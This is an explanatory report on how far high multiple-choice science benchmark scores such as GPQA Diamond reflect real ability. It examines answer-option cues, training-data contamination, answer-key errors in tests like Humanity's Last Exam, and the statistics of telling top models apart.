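Models did not use long reasoning well until developers trained them to. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and science questions with a fixed key. A multiple-choice science test consists entirely of such questions, so this training should raise scores on it more than on, say, a test of essay writing.

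OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model of this kind. In tests by Vals AI, it scored about 23 points higher on GPQA Diamond than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. But o1 differed from GPT-4o both in its training and in how much it wrote before answering, and OpenAI may have changed other things too, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The Qwen results don't separate training from longer answers either, because both modes use the same trained model. Reinforcement learning taught that model to reason at length, and the gain appears only when it does so.

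The main evidence that reinforcement learning sped up overall progress is timing. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models grew by about 0.35 units a year on their scale until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that. They think reasoning models probably explain the faster growth, and every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

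But OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024, five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. Other improvements may have started it, or the estimated date may be off. The acceleration is also not certain. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

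### The tests that developers choose to report

All the causes described so far have made models better at science questions in general. Developers can also raise a model's score on one test by more than its underlying ability improves, even if none of the test's questions leak into the training data.

A developer tries many versions of a model before release, varying the mix of training text and the reinforcement learning problems, and uses benchmarks to decide which to keep. Suppose ten versions are equally good at graduate science, but each happens to suit the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond a little better or worse, with a typical deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will land about 3 points above its true level. This involves no cheating, and an independent tester who runs the same questions will confirm the score, but the extra 3 points would disappear on a fresh set of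 questions. If the developer repeats this kind of choice throughout training, the gains can add up.

Developers have the most reason to do this with widely quoted tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

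A few benchmarks were popular with nearly all developers. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by combining the number of developers and the number of releases that featured them. GPQA Diamond came second overall, behind a mathematics contest called AIME 2025, and first among Western developers. MMLU-Pro came fourth, Humanity's Last Exam ninth and MMLU tenth. About three quarters of the announcements featured at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge, which include all the benchmarks named here except AIME 2025.

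Once a test is established, developers are slow to drop it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released more than five years after the test. Criticism does not seem to deter developers much. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a review that found many wrong answers in the biology and chemistry parts of Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues report that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the review.

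They conclude that developers use benchmarks less to take standard measurements than to tell a story of progress. Choosing which results to publish can make progress look faster, since a developer can leave out a test on which its model did badly. But this can't account for the rise on GPQA Diamond, where independent testers ran model after model whether or not the results were flattering.

The idea that a benchmark's popularity also affects how developers train their models is an inference. Baack and colleagues studied what developers announced, not how they built their models, and the best available statistics don't support the idea. If developers tuned their models to the tests they report, we would expect those tests to saturate sooner. Akhtar and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a benchmark appears in developers' technical reports and how saturated it is (a correlation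 of 0.05). Tests with hidden questions were also about as saturated as public ones, though only four tests had hidden questions.

This is weaker evidence against tuning than it seems. Akhtar and colleagues kept a test from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them, so their sample contains few tests that developers ignored. If tuning affects all well-known tests about equally, comparing those tests with each other will not reveal it.

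Older tests and tests with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed target until the leading scores converge. The link with age fits that explanation, but it fits a simpler one just as well, which is that models have improved and older tests have been given to more generations of them. Telling the two apart would require giving the same models new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The models would lose any points they had gained by tuning to the old questions but keep those gained by knowing more science.

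## How much of a score comes from the answer options or from having seen the questions?

A model can choose the right letter on a question it could not have answered unaided, either because the options reveal the answer or because its training data contained the question or a very similar one. Researchers test whether the options helped by hiding the question, removing the options or changing their order. They test for earlier exposure mainly by writing new questions of the same kind.

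### What the options give away

The simplest way to use the options is elimination, as when a student rules out two of the oligomycin options and guesses between the rest. A test-taker can also work backwards. To find the temperature at which a reaction reaches equilibrium, for example, they can put each of the four listed temperatures into the equation and see which one fits.

Answer options can also show a model that it has made a mistake. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically start on a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their answer is not on the list, they try again or check the options one by one. A scientist who makes a calculation error at work has no such list to check the result against.

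The way the wrong answers are written can also give away the right one. In an MMLU-Pro question about which parts of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, the right option lists six parts and each of the nine wrong ones lists three. Another question is about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, and it is the only one of the ten options without the unit J/K.

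Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K for the gas alone, which was not an option, and chose the nearest, 3.2. A test-taker who picked the odd one out would have answered correctly without doing any physics.

### Hiding the question

A model that sees only the answer options should score no better than chance, unless the options give away the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Artifacts or Abduction*, using four open models of the time and three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

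Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick right answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions left out of the training. It got 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing gets 10%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%. Going from four options to ten lowered the expected score from blind guessing, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options, and they seem to have made the right answer easier to spot. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model doesn't automatically use every cue in the options.

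| Test, with the question hidden | Chance floor | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | Llama 2 70B | 58.5% | Balepur and colleagues, 2024 |
| MMLU | 25% | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 39% | Chandak and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 41% | Chandak and colleagues |
| SuperGPQA, a larger test modelled on GPQA | 10% | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 34% | Chandak and colleagues |

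The strongest recent models can often pick the right answer from the options alone, without any such training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges and removed the third that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining items right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%, though 14 of the 18 models stayed close to chance. Filtering a test with one model may therefore not prevent a stronger model from answering from the options alone.

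These were law questions, and the form of the options matters a great deal. On another law exam, where the options were references such as "i and iii", scores were at chance with the same method. The options in the oligomycin item are similar, since "both rise" means little to someone who doesn't know the question. According to Chandak and colleagues, GPQA's writers also took steps against such cues. So GPT-5.6 would probably score well below 51.5% on GPQA with the questions hidden.

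### When answering from the options takes knowledge

One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", and only the first uses the wording of the civil code. A model that picks that option with the question hidden shows some knowledge of law.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three tests without the questions, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. To see how the models did this, they sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of them by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or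 tried to guess the missing question.

On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when it went on to pick the right answer, but only 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common when the model answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before. Still, much of this looks like what a well-prepared student does when unsure.

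For this reason, it would be wrong to subtract the options-only score from the normal one to measure a model's ability. GPT-5.6 got 95.8% on a sample of the questions left after Ovcharov's filter when it could see the questions. Subtracting its options-only score leaves 44 points, which could understate its ability, because a model that can pick the right option without seeing the question may well be able to produce the answer too.

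### Removing the options

A better way to measure how much the options add is to ask the same questions without them. The free answers then have to be marked, and Chandak and colleagues found that recent language models do this about as reliably as people when given the official answer. The questions also have to make sense without the options. Two annotators judged that only 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond items were specific enough and had a single right answer. On those 126, models scored over 20% lower without options, and the best model scored 60%.

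The ranking changed as well. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA Diamond, while smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune their chat models for free-form answers, which are what users want.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeated the comparison with newer models. A panel of five language models marked the free answers by majority vote. The last column of the table, calculated from Chen's figures, shows what share of the questions a model missed without options it got right with them. This share is (s − f) / (1 − f), where s is the score with options and f is the score without, assuming that options never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

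| GPQA Diamond | With options | Without options | Share of missed questions that options rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 31% |
| Best model | 91% | 77% | 61% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the otherwise missed questions right. The average model therefore gains little beyond chance, while the best model gains much more. That fits Ovcharov's finding that only a few strong models can infer much from the options.

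But these figures probably overstate how much the options help. Chen does not report removing questions that can't be answered without their options, and the marking was strict, since a tie among the judges counted as wrong. All 18 models in the free-answer test failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. That number fell to 3 when one judge's approval was enough.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) report much larger gaps in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They compared 27 models on 15 tests, and models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Part of this gap probably comes from marking errors, because a script compared each free answer with the official one and could miss a correct answer written in another form. Even so, OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, and guessing at random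 on the questions it missed would raise that only to 83% if each had four options. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was sometimes the right answer. When models answered freely before choosing from these altered options, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the ordinary options.

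Answer options can lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did substantially better without options on a test about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. When the options were shown, the models tended to look for reasons to justify one of them instead of following the story.

### Changing the order

Models' answers depend on the order of the options, even though it should make no difference. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), and every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that newer models still change their answers. With 20 options per question, shuffling changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options that the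 model rated almost impossible changed 15.3% and 6.0%.

A model's preference for one answer position can look like knowledge. In Ovcharov's test with hidden questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which seemed better than chance, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions.

Ovcharov separated position preference from use of the content by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its score for each position is how often it picks that position, so the four scores add up to 100% and average 25%, however strong its preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the last position, scoring 12% with the right answer first and 65% with it last, but it averaged 36%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and averaged 50%.

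Accuracy alone doesn't show how stable a model's answers are. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that a GPT model changed its answers less often when it answered MMLU questions in two stages, but its accuracy did not clearly improve. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) also reports worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right in every order of the options. It found that models become more sensitive to order as the number of options grows.

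This problem has to be small for the top models. If a model averages 96% over four orders of the answer options, it can miss at most 16% of the questions in at least one order. The true share is probably much lower, because a model that can't answer a question will usually miss it in several orders.

### How questions get into training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or close copies of them. The simplest case is an exact copy, such as a web page that reproduces the test with its answer key. Developers can search the data for long runs of words that match the test and delete them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that this still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions, any of which may lead a model to the answer.

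A search for similar wording finds more test questions in the training data. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 that only such a search flagged. But any search requires access to the training data, which the leading developers don't release.

Training on similar questions can raise a score even if the test questions never leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, although its developers had tried hard to remove duplicates. Further training on such rewordings also improved the model's accuracy on other questions from the same test. The gain was up to 22 points on MuSR, a reasoning test, while the score on a comparison test stayed flat. The model had apparently learned how to do that test rather than how to reason better.

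Outsiders can look for signs that a model has seen a question by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject doesn't reveal the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option much more often on existing tests than on newly generated ones. They sometimes succeeded on the new ones too, perhaps because some lists of options follow a pattern.

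Having seen a question doesn't always help, though. On the Ukrainian exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the longer hidden options almost word for word, and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%. Ovcharov found that when the models were given only the options, they did no better on those questions than on the other questions.

### What happens on new questions

The most informative test is to give models new questions. An early example is MMLU-CF, a newly collected equivalent of MMLU whose test questions stay private. *MMLU-CF* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested, with 73.4%, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The 14.6-point gap is an upper estimate of the effect of exposure, because the new test is meant to be challenging and its questions may be harder.

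Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the difficulty closer to constant in *VeRA*. They had a language model turn each mathematics problem into a small program that generates new versions, with different numbers, names and wording, and calculates the answers. They gave the old and new versions to 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tested rewritten GPQA Diamond questions.

| Test | Original questions | New versions | Change in points |
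|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.27% | 79.42% | +0.15 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the rewritten versions of both AIME contests, and their scores fell twice as much on the older one. AIME problems have no answer options, so options can't explain the drop. Rewriting also does not seem to make hard problems harder in general, since Beyond-AIME scores barely changed. Familiarity with the original problems is the best explanation, though only checking the training data could confirm it.

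Some models' scores fell much more than others. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, twice the average drop, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. A ranking based on familiar questions can therefore mislead even when most of the models have improved.

The result for GPQA Diamond is more reassuring, since the models' scores didn't fall on average, but the test is also weaker. A program can't calculate the answer to a conceptual question, so Cheng and colleagues needed another way to check the rewritten questions. And if a rewritten question depends on the same fact as the original, a model that learned the fact from a leaked copy will still get it right.

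Newer models also have this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and the stronger Kimi-K3.1-Pro also fell, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so exposure to the originals may not explain the whole drop.

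### What this means for a score of 96%

The comparison with and without options allows a rough estimate of what GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond would be without them. If a model scores s with options, and the options let it correctly answer a share r of the questions it would otherwise miss, its score without them is (s − r) / (1 − r). With r at 25%, this is the usual correction for guessing.

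| Share of missed questions that options rescue | Estimated score without options | Points due to options |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 95.1% | 1 |
| 61% (the best model in Chen's comparison) | 90.5% | 6 |
| 80% (assumed, for a model that uses options still better) | 81.5% | 15 |

The most reasonable estimate is that the answer options add about 6 points, though 15 is possible. Exposure to the questions may add a few more. The average on GPQA Diamond shows no sign of exposure, but it could hide a larger effect in one model, and the AIME results show that exposure can add 14 points on a well-known test. Together, the two effects plausibly explain between 5 and 20 of the 96 points, most likely near the lower end.

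The answer options explain even less of the rise since 2023. GPT-4 also had the options when it scored 39%, and guessing accounts for a large part of a score that low. The usual correction for guessing lowers it to about 19%. If Astra would score between 81% and 91% without options, the improvement is 62 to 72 points, more than the 57 points between the published scores.

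## When can a test no longer separate the best models?

A test can no longer separate the best models when errors in its answer key and chance can shift scores by as much as the gaps between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so it missed about seven of the 198 questions. A better model can beat that score only if the answer key is right about some of those seven, and a model that scores a point lower may just have been unlucky on two questions.

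### Errors in the answer key

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three kinds of faulty question. In the first, the wording allows several answers but the key accepts only one. In the second, the key is wrong. In the third, the scoring script rejects a right answer because of its form, such as "4.00" where the key has "4". This third fault matters less on multiple-choice tests, where the script only has to find a letter.

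Researchers have been correcting benchmarks for years. In a well-known early example, Gema and colleagues re-annotated questions from MMLU to create MMLU-Redux. But one round of corrections may not be enough. *Fantastic Bugs* reports more invalid questions in MMLU's high-school mathematics section and in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after another team had cleaned both.

The evidence for GPQA Diamond is indirect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used a statistical screen that can pick out questions on which weak models answer almost at random and strong models agree on an option other than the official answer. The screen flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered, or 3.6%. One flagged question is about which of four pitfalls in genomics most often cause hard-to-spot errors, and specialists might well disagree about the answer.

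But a good distractor can produce the same pattern on a question with a correct key, and it takes a specialist to tell the two apart. The audit did not establish whether any of the six keys was wrong, so the 3.6% is only a rough guide to the error rate.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several teams have audited Humanity's Last Exam, and all of them found many more errors. FutureHouse did the first audit in July 2025. It compared the exam's answers with published research and found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's organisers then did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

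*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73% of questions that were revised or unresolved can't all be counted as faulty.

Their results do allow an estimate of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points (from 14% to 52%) on text-only questions whose wording or answer they changed, and by 10 points (from 33% to 43%) on the full text-only exam. The first rise would produce the second if the changed questions made up about 26% of the exam. The scores of four other models imply the same share, and those of two more imply 24% and 29%.

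*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the highest error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each of 202 physics questions without images, and physics doctoral students reviewed the 98 it never got right. The reviewers blamed the question or its official answer in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in 8. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 minus a cosine. This ratio cannot be negative, but the official answer is −√2. The model answered 2 − √2.

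Removing the 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise came from deleting questions the model had missed. It had answered about 96 of the original 202 questions correctly, so if all 86 had been wrong answers, its score on the remaining 116 would have been 83%. The reliability of the new score therefore depends on the reviewers' judgments about which questions to remove.

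The reviewers made those judgments after seeing the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which may have swayed them in the model's favour. Two people reviewed 84 of the questions. They disagreed about the cause of the error on 24, and a third reviewer settled those.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower error rate for physics, where 16 of 99 questions had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The project also dropped 11 questions, some because they had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

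| Audit of Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | Share found faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder | Biology and chemistry | About 29% | Answer wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | About 26% (inferred from scores) | Wording or answer needed revision |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 in physics | At least 43% | Answer wrong, or question ambiguous or incomplete |
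| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% | Answer wrong or physically impossible |

The figures from the two physics audits differ partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted questions that left out a necessary assumption. Their 43% is a minimum under their definition, because they did not check the questions the model got right. At even the lowest figure in the table, roughly one question in six would have a wrong answer.

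### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Reviewers checked answers only lightly. The exam's organisers instructed them to see whether an answer made sense, but let them skip this check if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

The filter that made the exam hard probably did more to raise the share of faulty questions. The organisers kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

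According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers also offered contributors $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A contributor who had made a mistake in a solution would have seen the models disagree with it and might have taken that as a sign that the question could win a prize.

GPQA Diamond filtered in the opposite direction, selecting questions on which expert checkers agreed with the answer key. A wrong key would usually survive only if the checkers made the same mistake as the writer or reached the same answer for a bad reason. This probably explains why GPQA Diamond seems to have far fewer errors, though it is also a hard test written by specialists.

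### What a 5% error rate does to the top scores

If the answer key for a 198-question test is wrong on 5% of the questions, a test-taker who answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on about 10 of them and score 95%.

These errors hardly matter while scores are low. A model that knows the answers to half the questions will miss 94 of the 188 sound ones, so the 10 wrong keys account for only about a tenth of its apparent mistakes. But a model that knows 98% of the answers will miss only about four sound questions. The wrong keys then account for more than two thirds of its apparent mistakes, and a developer looking for the model's weaknesses will mostly find errors in the test.

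A model can score above the 95% ceiling if it sometimes picks the wrong answer that the key marks as correct. Astra matched 191 keys on GPQA Diamond, so even if it got all 188 sound questions right, it must have matched at least three of the 10 wrong keys.

Luck alone could separate the best models' scores. If the correct answer is missing from a question's four options, a model has to guess, and it will match the answer key a quarter of the time. On 10 such questions, it would have a 47% chance of matching the key on three or more.

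A model that has read many textbooks and student forums may also work out the official answer when it rests on a common misconception or an obvious misprint. Or the question and its key may have leaked into the training data. In all these cases, a score above the ceiling doesn't show that the model knows more science than one that scores exactly 95%.

The simplest explanation of a score above 95% on GPQA Diamond is that fewer than 5% of its answer keys are wrong. If the six flagged items were all faulty and the unscreened questions had the same error rate, the ceiling would be 96.4%, almost exactly Astra's score. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has confirmed those six errors, but it shows that scores may have little room left to rise.

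### How much of a gap is chance?

Even with a perfect key, a score depends partly on which questions the writers happened to include. The 198 questions can be treated as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. A model that would get 95% of the whole pool right will score a little higher on some draws and a little lower on others. The standard error measures the typical size of this deviation:

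SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s) / n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.95 and n = 198, the standard error is about 1.5 points, or three questions.

Both models' scores contain this kind of error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores is √2 times as large as that of a single score, or about 2.2 points. A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level, so two models that score around 95% on GPQA Diamond must differ by about 4.3 points, or eight to nine questions.

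The actual gaps at the top are much smaller. Vals AI scores the top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so the first leads the second by half a question and the second leads the third by one. GPT-6 Astra holds the first two places in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at two settings for how much it reasons.

Longer tests can detect smaller gaps. The table shows what the formula gives for four tests if two models score around 95%.

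| Test | Questions | Standard error at 95% | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

For a gap half as large to be statistically significant, a test needs four times as many questions. To separate two models that score about 95% and are one point apart, a test would need about 3,650 questions, more than 18 times as many as GPQA Diamond has.

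Some newer tests are even shorter. According to Artificial Analysis, the science part of its current index consists of 70 computer-based research tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 physics problems from CritPt. If two models score around 50% on 70 tasks, their scores on a single run must differ by at least 17 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

### What repeated runs and paired comparisons improve

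Running a test several times and averaging the scores reduces the effect of luck. Imagine a model that always gets 180 of a test's 198 questions right, gets each of another 12 right three times out of four, and always misses the last 6. Its average is 189 right answers, or 95.5%. A single run will typically land about 0.8 points above or below that, while the average of 16 runs will typically be within 0.2 points.

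This makes the score more precise for these 198 questions, but the model might still do better or worse on another 198. If the standard error also covers the choice of questions, 16 runs reduce it only from 1.5 points to 1.3.

Published results show similarly small gains. GPT-5 scored 84.5% in tests by Epoch AI. For that score, the formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points for a single run, and Epoch AI reports 2.2. For Claude Opus 4.1, the formula gives 3.1 and Epoch AI reports 3.2.

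A paired comparison helps more. It counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't show which model is better. Both models answer the same questions and often miss the same hard ones, but the 4.3-point threshold treats them as if they had taken different tests.

Say model A gets 191 of 198 questions right and model B gets 188. The strongest evidence that A is better would be if B missed the same seven questions as A plus three more. But if the models were equally good, each question on which they differed would be equally likely to favor either one, so all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time. Five such questions would all favor the same model 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time.

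The smallest significant lead is therefore six questions, or 3 points, and it is significant only if the weaker model gets no question right that the stronger one gets wrong. If the stronger model gets 12 questions right that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one gets 6 right that the stronger one misses, the lead is also six questions, but two equal models would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time.

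Astra scores about 191 out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, so a new model would need 197 to beat it by six questions on a single run. If the answer key has more than one error, a model could reach 197 only by giving at least one wrong answer that matches the key. GPQA Diamond can therefore still show that a model is clearly worse than Astra, but it can hardly show that one is better.

Neither method corrects for differences in how testers set up the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that testers make choices at every stage that can change the result. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, and attributes the gap to differences in settings. That 10-point gap is far larger than the spread among the top models in today's rankings.

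### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues use a single number to compare the gaps between models' scores with the gaps chance could produce. They count a benchmark as saturated only if scores are also near the ceiling. The true ceiling is rarely known, so they use the best score to date instead.

Their saturation index starts from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. The standard error of the gap between them is

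SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁) / m + s₅(1 − s₅) / m)

where m stands in for the number of questions. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the first and fifth models are tied. It falls to 0.37 when the gap between their scores is one standard error and to 0.02 at two standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

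They set m to the square root of the actual number of questions, n (m = n^α, with α = 0.5), rather than to n itself, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If m were n, the standard errors of the largest tests would be tiny, and those tests would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

This choice has a large effect. For example, on a test of 198 questions where the best model scores 96.3% and the fifth-best 94.7%, the gap is 1.6 points.

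| | α = 0.5 (default) | α = 1 (actual number of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| m | 14.1 | 198 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.8 points | 2.1 points |
| R | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Saturation index | 0.96 (very high) | 0.55 (moderate) |

The default setting treats the test as if it had 14 questions. Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter by recalculating the index for all 60 benchmarks. With α = 1, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But only 18.3% stayed in the same category on the five-level scale from very low to very high. Using the third-best score instead of the fifth left 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore much better for comparing how saturated two tests are than for judging whether a given test is saturated.

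The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this as stagnation.

GPQA Diamond is another example. They list a best score of 87.7% and a fifth-best of 82.9%, which gives an index of about 0.80. The best score has since risen by more than eight points, so it was still some way below the ceiling. The test has 198 questions, not the 564 they list, but correcting this only raises the index to 0.88, which is in the same category. With the corrected count, setting α to 1 lowers the index to 0.16, which counts as low.

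### Do multiple-choice tests saturate faster?

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This count depends heavily on α. The default α makes every standard error larger than the number of questions justifies, which raises every saturation index. With α = 1, fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably reach those levels.

Akhtar and colleagues proposed six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate. To test them, 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its languages and who wrote the questions.

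| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people last longer than machine-generated or mixed ones | All 60, by who wrote the questions | Expert-curated tests were less saturated than others of similar age |
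| Tests with a fixed set of answers saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 fixed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | Weak trend with age, and no clear link with use once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |

The fourth result suggests that the multiple-choice format alone does not explain fast saturation. The study also reports a p-value of 0.40 for the difference in age between the two groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. This one suggests that the comparison is fair, because neither group is clearly older, but it doesn't measure the effect of the format on saturation.

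If about half the tests in each group are saturated, groups of this size would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, so the multiple-choice format may still speed up saturation somewhat.

The comparison of public and private tests is much weaker, because only four of the tests were private. If keeping the questions secret halved the chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the study would find no difference. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that secrecy is useless.

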